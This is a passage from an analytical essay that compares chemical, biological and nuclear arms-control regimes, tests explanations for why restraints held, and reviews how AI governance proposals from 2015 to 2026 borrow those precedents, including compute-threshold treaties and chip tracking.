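Syria's punishment was weak. The United States launched airstrikes after sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and after a chlorine attack on Douma a year later. The Security Council approved neither strike, and the first did not prevent the Douma attack. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. They had never imposed this penalty before, but L'Orient Today calls it largely symbolic.

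#### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW to search the country. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and copied tens of thousands of pages of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

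The munitions were empty, but Syria also declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September (United Nations, 2026, *The situation in the Middle East*). Syria had regained its rights as a member in July, by consensus (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In August inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014. In early November they found more equipment that they believe belonged to the programme (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

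Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. Former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, and the organisation asked Syria to keep them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier, and opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that the country will ever have a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli airstrikes hit some of the sites (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The government is also preparing its first trial over the attacks, and the suspects include several former major generals, according to The National (2026).

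### Novichok and other poisons

In March 2018 attackers put a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, survived, as did his daughter. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

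The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Russia had never declared a Novichok programme, and the schedules did not list the agents. Less than six months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW had correctly confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, but the confirmation did not cover undeclared weapons. Members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first time they had changed the schedules.

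In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found another Novichok in his blood. Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that chemists can also make. It is more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, replied that any chemical used to kill someone by its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. Russia rejects the accusation.

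Inspections are poorly suited to preventing such murders. They can reveal the factories and depots an army would need for a gas war, but an assassin needs only a tiny amount of poison, which one small laboratory can make.

### Allegations in Ukraine

Most accusations against Russia in its war with Ukraine concern CS, a tear gas. Police may use CS on crowds, but the convention forbids its use as a method of warfare. CS can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire, and troops under attack may mistake it for something deadlier and retaliate. Ukraine also accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War and farmers now use to treat soil.

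The number of alleged incidents has risen quickly. Ukraine had reported at least 4,600 by November 2024, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank, and more than 12,500 by March 2026 (Ukraine, 2026). Nobody outside Ukraine has checked most of them. OPCW laboratories have confirmed CS in samples from the front on three occasions. They have not confirmed chloropicrin, although the United States in 2024 and Dutch and German intelligence agencies in 2025 accused Russia of using it. The European Union refers only to "credible reports" of chloropicrin.

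Confirming which chemical was used does not establish who used it. The OPCW cannot open an investigation on its own initiative (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025), and its team for identifying attackers has a mandate only for Syria. Ukraine therefore investigated one case itself, with technical help from the OPCW, and concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on a border guard post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW found that the way Ukraine had collected and stored its evidence met OPCW standards, but it did not say who was responsible (Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026).

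On 19 November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect in at least seven such attacks. Six days later 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using tear gas in battle. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. In July, Russian state media reported Tarabrin's claim that Ukrainian troops had used chloropicrin in January and April 2026.

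Russia has faced only minor diplomatic consequences. It has failed to win election to the OPCW's Executive Council three years in a row. No government has asked for a challenge inspection, perhaps because an inspection would be of little use when soldiers can carry the grenades anywhere.

### Surplus weapons or a real restraint

One explanation for the convention's success is that armies no longer needed the weapons. If the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out their 1990 agreement, they would have destroyed about 58,000 tonnes, or 80 per cent of all that states later declared, without a worldwide treaty. Some of the states that probably valued chemical weapons most, such as North Korea, stayed out. Syria joined only to avoid an attack and then hid part of its programme.

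But the 1990 agreement never took effect, and without the convention Russia might well have stopped halfway when its money ran out. The convention gave other governments a reason to pay for the destruction, and its inspectors gave each side confidence that the other was also destroying its weapons. It also covered countries such as India and South Korea, which were not part of the superpowers' agreement. The convention therefore probably deserves more credit for getting the destruction completed and making it hard to reverse than for the original decision to disarm.

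The other explanation is that the ban deterred states from using chemical weapons openly. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, publicly admitted in 1988 that his country had used gas, and argued that Iran had used it first. Assad's government and Russia, by contrast, have denied every attack attributed to them. A state that must deny its attacks cannot easily train whole armies for gas warfare or fire thousands of chemical shells. If each of the 336 attacks in the largest count for Syria used 300 kg of chemicals, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be about 100 tonnes, or 4 per cent of what Iraq used against Iran and the Kurds.

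The comparison is rough because the two wars were very different. The smaller scale of the attacks in Syria may also be due more to the loss of its declared stocks than to any need for secrecy. Assad's forces had far less sarin after 2014, and chlorine is a much less effective weapon. Assad also faced few consequences for denying the attacks while Russia protected him in the Security Council, and he kept using gas for years.

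Ukraine is a harder test of the ban, because Russia has a large chemical industry and is fighting the kind of trench war in which gas once seemed useful. If the accusations are true, Russia has broken the ban thousands of times, but mostly with a tear gas that seldom kills, and there is no good evidence that it has used nerve agents on the battlefield. It may have chosen tear gas because it worries about the reaction to a deadlier attack, or simply because it has plenty of explosives and needs gas only to force soldiers out of cover.

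## Why some restraints held: explanations tested against the cases

The scores below are rough judgements on the five measures of success. "Change" means how much behaviour differed from what would probably have happened without the rule.

| Regime | Membership | Compliance | Change | Durability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | Medium: the United States refused | Low: Germany evaded it, then armies fired gas shells | Low: gas became a standard weapon | Low: no longer binding by 1917 | Low: no sign of any |
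| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Medium: the United States and Japan stayed out until the 1970s | Medium: Italy and Iraq violated it | Medium: soldiers also disliked gas and feared retaliation | High: in force since 1928 | Not applicable: armies already had gas |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Medium: France stayed out | Medium: it held until the Soviet breakout | Low: a record year of tests followed | Low: under three years | Low: tests resumed within four years |
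| Partial test ban, 1963 | Medium: France and China refused | High: no superpower test in the air since | High for fallout, low for new weapons | High: over 60 years | Low: laboratories tested underground |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | High: both superpowers joined | High: no known violation | Low to medium: orbit was a poor place for a bomb | High, but Russia may break it | Unclear: few plans to delay |
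| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | High: nearly every state | Medium: Iraq and North Korea cheated | Medium: allies' pressure also mattered | High: one withdrawal | Medium: probably several years for North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | High: 190 parties | Low: the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme | Unclear: most armies had little interest | High: over 50 years | Unclear: Soviet work expanded |
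| Gene-splicing pause, 1974 | High: leaders of the field joined | High: no known breach in open research | Medium: a short halt and new safety rules | Low, by design | Low: seven months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | High: 193 members | Medium: Syria cheated | Medium: much of the stock was surplus | High: nearly 30 years | Not applicable: armies already had the weapons |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Medium: nine required states are missing | High: only non-signatories are known to have tested | Unclear: most testing had already stopped | Medium: 30 years, never in force | Unclear: nobody knows what tests would have produced |
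| Human cloning bans, from 1997 | Medium: dozens of countries | High: no verified birth | Low to medium: danger and weak demand mattered more | High: over 20 years | Medium: the bans prevented trials |
| Heritable editing rules, from 2015 | Medium: many countries | Medium: one known violator | Medium: companies are holding back | Medium: the US rule needs yearly renewal | Medium: no known birth in eight years |
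| Call against mirror bacteria, 2024 | High: no known group dissents in practice | High: no known attempt | Medium: some scientists gave up a goal | Too early | Too early |

The table has no row for the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy because governments never adopted it. Most cases score medium or lower for change, because something other than the rule could usually have produced much of the same restraint.

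### Low military value

A common explanation is that governments ban only weapons they have little use for. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists a weapon's ineffectiveness among the qualities that help a ban succeed. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that most governments have renounced gas, while the nuclear powers keep their bombs, which cause far more suffering but are much more valuable to them.

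Several cases fit well with the explanation that states give up weapons they have little use for. Nixon gave up germ weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal, and the superpowers destroyed chemical weapons meant for a war they no longer expected.

But gas has some military value. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. They argue that far more armies would use gas if military value alone decided the matter. Governments have also limited weapons they valued highly. Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the great powers' battleships, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Both arrangements later collapsed, but each lasted more than a decade.

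The slow spread of nuclear weapons is the hardest case for this explanation. The bomb is extremely valuable, and dozens of countries could build one, but only four have acquired it since 1968. It was plausibly worth less to Sweden or South Korea than to a great power, because they expected American help in a war, but then the explanation depends on alliances as much as on the weapon.

The claim that only useless weapons get banned can also be circular. Price and Tannenwald argued that legal and moral opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. An army that never trains with a weapon will find it of little use, so a historian may mistake an effect of the ban for its cause. The claim still fairly describes most complete and lasting bans, but it is wrong about temporary limits and non-proliferation.

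### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth offer a broader account. Arms control is desirable to a government when a weapon's "horribleness" outweighs its military value. By horribleness they mean cruel injuries, indiscriminate harm to civilians, or a threat to the political order or to stability in a crisis. They think control is feasible when:

- the rule draws a clear line that everyone understands;
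- armed forces can obey it under wartime conditions;
- each party can tell whether the others are complying;
- only a few states need to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth apply these criteria to 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. They find that complete bans usually survive war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The ban on gas, for example, was easier to keep than the rules on submarines and bombing. The US-Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

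The contrast between gas and submarines also supports Legro's explanation that armies disliked gas, while navies had trained for submarine warfare. One comparison cannot show which of the two explanations mattered more. The criteria also have no fixed weights, so it is easy to find one that fits an outcome after the fact. Scharre and Lamberth call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", but one of the exceptions was the largest biological weapons programme in history. They count an agreement as successful if states restrain themselves, without estimating what those states would have done without the agreement.

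Lamberth and Scharre find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference and that fear of reprisal matters more. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This pattern fits the spread of gas in the First World War. Fear of reprisal explains little about cloning or the slow spread of nuclear weapons, because retaliation in kind was not the main danger of a violation.

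### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms races are expensive for both sides, so rivals should often gain from agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government could remove the fear by letting inspectors look anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments refuse because an inspector who can find a hidden weapon can also learn where to attack. An agreement is possible only if:

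least monitoring that deters cheating ≤ most monitoring that each side can safely allow

The left side depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified version of their model, which ignores the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay if:

[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

- p is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon before the other side can react.
- m is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
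- S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which a cheat loses when caught.
- G is what the weapon is worth to the cheat, compared with being caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the effort.

The model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known at once, so the square brackets contain the total chance that cheating comes to light.

Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If the weapon takes a long time to build, so that p is 0.05, monitoring has to catch an unfinished effort only about 11 per cent of the time. If a state can build it quickly, so that p is 0.2, the figure rises to about 88 per cent. Now suppose any inspection good enough to catch more than half of such efforts would also expose the inspected country to attack. The two rivals could then agree to limit the slow weapon but not the fast one.

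If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would expose a violation immediately, so the complying side would be no worse off than without an agreement.

Governments can also do without inspectors if their own spies and satellites can detect violations. Battleships didn't require inspections because they took years to build in open shipyards. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required them, because a country could quickly mobilise civilian aircraft and trained reservists. The British government opposed these inspections partly because they would reveal what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The powers reached no agreement on limiting aircraft or armies.

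The 1987 missile treaty shows how negotiators can make inspections safer for the country being inspected. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. It later proposed intrusive access to only one missile plant, where a sensor would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

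The most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Many of the disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials privately discussing the danger inspections posed to him, so this was not just an excuse for obstruction. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think inspections that posed no danger to Saddam could have prevented the 2003 war. That is a bold claim, since the American government had other reasons for wanting him gone.

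In some cases, the objection that inspectors would learn a country's secrets may have been a pretext. A government that dislikes an agreement can always raise it, as the United States did when it rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

The Biological Weapons Convention is also an awkward case for the theory, because governments signed it when nobody could check compliance. Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an arrangement under which neither side arms. The convention was not a deal in that sense, because the Soviet Union kept arming after it signed. The model does not cover the United States, which had already given up its weapons, because it excludes states that would not arm anyway.

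Unverified treaties are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Some of that 40 per cent presumably cover things that satellites or spies can see, and others may forbid what no party wanted. The paper also counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Its categories are loose, since it groups treaties that have inspectors with the US-Soviet missile limits of the 1970s, which each side checked with its own satellites.

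Inspection methods did not get worse after the 1990s, so politics must explain much of the decline. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to agree. Gorbachev's rise would be an example.

### Telling military from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies are hardest to monitor safely. They use two variables:

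- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on how each version looks, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert one into the other.
- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is in use everywhere, inspectors who come to check one weapon will see many other secrets.

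In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability increases the monitoring an agreement needs, and high integration reduces how much is safe. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where agreements are least likely. They classify the main weapons as follows.

| Technology | Easy to tell apart? | Wide use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, 1957–1970 | Yes | No | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, without inspectors |
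| Nuclear, from 1945 | No | No | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, 1915–1953 | No | No | Ban on use only |
| Chemical, from 1850 | No | In the economy, but not the armed forces | Ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, from 1953 | No | In the economy, but not the armed forces | Ban without inspections |
| Space, from 1970 | No | Yes | No new limits on weapons |

This helps explain why the orbital ban did not need inspectors. In 1966 an American report concluded that it would be "extremely difficult" for the Soviet Union to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. Nuclear plants are much harder to judge from outside, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are separate from most other military activity, so a government can admit inspectors without revealing much about its army.

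Space is also a good test, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle was civilian but could not find a good way to prove it. The talks stalled in 1979, although the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June. Poor relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may explain why later talks failed in the 1980s, but the first talks had stalled months before the invasion.

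The theory explains chemical and biological weapons less well. In their dataset, Vaynman and Volpe give the two technologies the same ratings for the modern period, but put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. They justify placing chemistry outside by saying that chemical weapons had only a niche role in armed forces, but this was also true of biological weapons. The two variables therefore cannot explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Three other factors explain the difference better: biological stocks are small, biotechnology firms feared more for their secrets than chemical firms did, and trade penalties won over chemical companies.

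They judge that 23 of 29 episodes strongly support the theory and none contradicts it. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because they rated both the technologies and the outcomes knowing how each episode ended. The theory also predicts "modest" prospects for technologies with only one of the two problems, which is compatible with almost any result. The chemical inspections and the failed missile talks of the 1960s both count as strong support for this prediction.

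Cloning, gene splicing and heritable editing are outside the dataset because they are not weapons. An edited embryo looks much like any other in a fertility clinic, and the same editing tools treat patients, so by these criteria the rules on heritable editing should be very hard to enforce. Yet they have mostly held so far. Enforcement differs from the weapons cases, though, because a government can threaten its own doctors with prison, which it cannot do to a rival army.

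### Chokepoints and pressure from great powers

Producing fissile material is a chokepoint in making nuclear weapons, and it is unusually well suited to inspection. Coe and Vaynman note that the plants are large, few and slow, while a state could do the later work of building the bomb quickly and in many places, including secret military bases. The NPT's inspectors concentrate on the material, where they can learn the most at the least risk to the host state.

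The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among suppliers, is meant to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear weapons. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the rapid spread of drones has seriously weakened it, while the NPT has benefited from the difficulty of building a bomb. Agreements to limit supply work better when buyers have few other sources.

But a chokepoint only slows a determined state, and biological weapons have remained rare without one. Chokepoints also cannot explain why countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Sweden, stopped pursuing nuclear weapons.

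Pressure from great powers explains some of these decisions. American threats were probably decisive in Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on the United States for defence. Pressure works much less well on a state that has another protector or is willing to accept isolation, and North Korea and Pakistan got the bomb despite it. It also doesn't explain why the great powers restrained themselves. They did not always apply pressure either, for example when Iraq carried out gas attacks in the 1980s.

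The supply chokepoint and American pressure reinforced each other. Because a bomb programme took years and needed imported plants, the United States had time to discover it and could withhold the plants.

### Norms and weak demand

If moral disapproval were enough by itself, governments would have given up nuclear weapons before gas. Disapproval is also selective. A 1995 treaty bans lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, though killing them remains legal. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban has held partly because it is narrow and still lets armies use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

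Norms explain restraint better where the target could not retaliate. Lamberth and Scharre regard the "nuclear taboo" as a rare example of this, because since 1945 nuclear powers have fought countries without the bomb and not used it against them. They add that the taboo may be weakening. American restraint with gas in the Pacific war is similar.

Disapproval probably works best when institutions support it. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco contrasts the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has both strong institutions and a taboo behind it, with the fragile rule against bullets that expand in the body. But even the convention did not stop Syria from using chlorine as a weapon for years.

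Weak demand helps explain restraint in civilian technology, as low military value does for weapons. Weak demand accounts for much of the restraint on human cloning, and low military value for much of the restraint on conventional weapons in orbit. Neither explains the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which many states considered acquiring, or the restraint on heritable genome editing, which now has investors.

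### A dozen connected cases

Weak demand comes closest to a general explanation, because most of the complete bans that lasted cover something that few actors badly wanted. For technologies that many did want, the most convincing explanation comes from the nuclear case, where a chokepoint gave powerful states time to notice a programme and the means to stop it. Theories about monitoring explain the form of an agreement better than they explain whether states would have restrained themselves without one. The evidence that norms independently caused restraint is the weakest, although they plausibly strengthened restraint that had other causes.

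Even these conclusions are uncertain. If each of the six explanatory factors is either present or absent in a given case, there are 64 possible combinations, but the table has only 13 regimes. Most combinations therefore have no example among these regimes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of each factor.

The cases are not independent either. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) dominated most of the weapons negotiations, so better relations between them could produce several successes at once. Later rules also borrowed from earlier ones. The Biological Weapons Convention builds on the Geneva Protocol, and the scientists who oppose mirror bacteria met at Asilomar because of the 1975 conference there. Scharre and Lamberth think that one successful agreement makes the next more likely. If they are right, a run of successes is weaker evidence for any general theory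 than the same number of unconnected successes would be.

The same event can also support different theories. The superpowers failed to freeze their missile numbers in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. In another study, Vaynman and a different co-author, Volpe, say the satellites made little difference. They instead credit the move of military missiles to underground silos, away from civilian launch sites, which made the missiles easier to recognise.

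Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because the governments and much of the politics stay the same. The second round of missile talks in the 1980s succeeded after negotiators redesigned the inspections, and the anti-satellite talks failed while the same governments were agreeing on missiles. Both comparisons support the argument about monitoring, although Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds of missile talks. For weak demand, the closest comparison is between cloning pets and cloning people, but the law, the danger and public disgust differed as well as the demand.

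## 2015 to 2026: how proposals for AI use these precedents

Proposals to restrain advanced AI borrow more from nuclear history than from any other precedent. In 2025 Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English, and found more in their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI, examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and make recommendations. The 43 works cover four problem areas:

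- **Early development.** Some works study the years from the discovery of fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Ord, for example, concludes from the leaks at Los Alamos that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to give them time for safety work just before they build a powerful system.
- **International security.** Others apply theories of deterrence and arms races. One model of a technology race finds that spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers then release immature systems sooner.
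- **International institutions.** Many authors look for a model agency or treaty, most often the IAEA.
- **Safety regulation at home.** Nuclear regulators make operators show in advance that risks are below a set limit, and some authors want the same rule for AI developers.

Hatz argues that many uses of the nuclear comparison do not depend on close similarity, in reply to critics who often object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to help. Researchers can draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary to discuss subjects such as deterrence, and for examples of approaches that failed. They can also use it to make radical ideas respectable, because governments once took similar ones seriously. Even finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

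This is convincing, but the standard is low. A comparison can suggest a proposal without giving any reason to expect it to work, and respectability helps bad radical ideas as much as good ones. Hatz also excluded papers that reject the comparison without recommending anything, so the sample probably favours papers that found the comparison useful.

### An inspection agency for AI

In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This body would inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and test compliance with safety standards.

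Hatz finds that most analyses of the idea stress its limits. Some objections concern AI, such as the difficulty of inspecting software, and others concern the IAEA, which has had trouble enforcing its rules. Governments also agree much less about AI's dangers than they did about the atomic bomb's after Hiroshima.

Another problem is that IAEA inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as these. An agency for AI would have to start with the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. The US-Soviet missile inspections may therefore be a closer precedent than the IAEA, but they were much narrower.

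### Limiting spread and sharing the benefits

Emery‑Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a model they call "NPT+". It has three parts:

1. A few major powers keep the most advanced AI and stop it from spreading, for example through export controls.
2. These powers agree on norms for how they will use it.
3. Other countries receive compensation, which could include using AI systems remotely without possessing them.

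They consider non-proliferation the only multilateral approach to a powerful military technology with a strong precedent. It protects the great powers' position and leaves them less to fear from a violation, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. But excluded states resent the rules, exporters want to sell, and great powers tend to overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced CoCom, their strict system of export controls against communist countries, with a weaker arrangement.

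NPT+ also does little to restrain the countries inside the club. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their warheads partly because extra warheads added little once each side could survive an attack and retaliate. If every advance in AI remains worth some risk, fewer competitors will still take it.

The alternative is to limit the great powers too and verify that they comply. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers accepting such limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1987 treaty, under which the superpowers scrapped a whole class of missiles, is not an example because both kept other nuclear missiles. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also consider reviving the 1946 idea of an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

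*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes that member states regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits with poorer countries, and together deny chips and cloud computing to states that stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts similar pressure on states outside it by restricting their trade in chemicals. An international body would set the standards for AI, and national governments would enforce them. The body's own experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips.

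The club in NPT+ could include China, but O'Keefe's is built around the United States and its democratic allies, which dominate the supply of chips. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

O'Keefe also warns that a country might accept chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), then leave the agreement but keep them. The nuclear regime has the same weakness, as India and North Korea showed. Sharing remote access would be safer because the supplier can cut it off, but it would leave the recipient dependent on the supplier. O'Keefe expects his plan to work best if private companies do most of the development, since governments may be lenient with their own projects.

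### Treating chips as fissile material

Both plans depend on controlling chips, as nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for uranium and plutonium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, develops the comparison. It recommends that governments monitor shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories and use features in the chips that reveal their location. This is a non-proliferation policy, meant to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and it would not limit the great powers. The paper also recommends guarding model weights against theft and having AI companies block malicious uses, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

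Chip tracking could also support an agreement between great powers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres would probably be hard to find. Nuclear inspectors likewise track nuclear material, but before 1991 they missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme. Chip records could similarly mislead inspectors if a state hid some chips before counting began.

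### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and might dominate them if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project by secretly degrading the model's training, launching a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bombing a data centre. The prospect of such attacks should deter states from starting.

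They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between AI powers. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Mutual assured destruction discourages states from using weapons they already have. Sabotage would prevent a state from acquiring a capability, so the attacks on nuclear sites in Syria and Iran are closer precedents. But the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Syria and Iran could not. The bombing of Iran also led the country to shut inspectors out. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.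 It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had commissioned Grace's study of Szilard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could later admit other powers.

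The draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval and the authorities monitor the work.
- Below 10²², there are no restrictions.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, data on power use and challenge inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

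A rough calculation shows how these limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. A hidden group of 16 would therefore need:

- to reach 10²²: 10²² ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks
- to reach 10²⁴: 100 times as long, or about four years

A small group of chips could quickly break the rule on approval but would take years to reach the level that is banned outright. Thirty such groups, with chips worth about $15 million, could reach that level in under two months if they shared the work efficiently. Inspectors would mainly need to stop anyone from combining hidden chips on this scale.

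The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The research limits may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. The experts at the Washington naval conference thought it was impossible to police research into new gases, and no later arms treaty has depended so heavily on policing research.

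Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. They say the political will for it does not yet exist. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They believe the danger of extinction outweighs the treaty's drawbacks, even if its probability is only 10 per cent. Someone who thought the danger much smaller could reasonably reject the treaty.

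### The dispute of 2026

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for prohibition in Time that September. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

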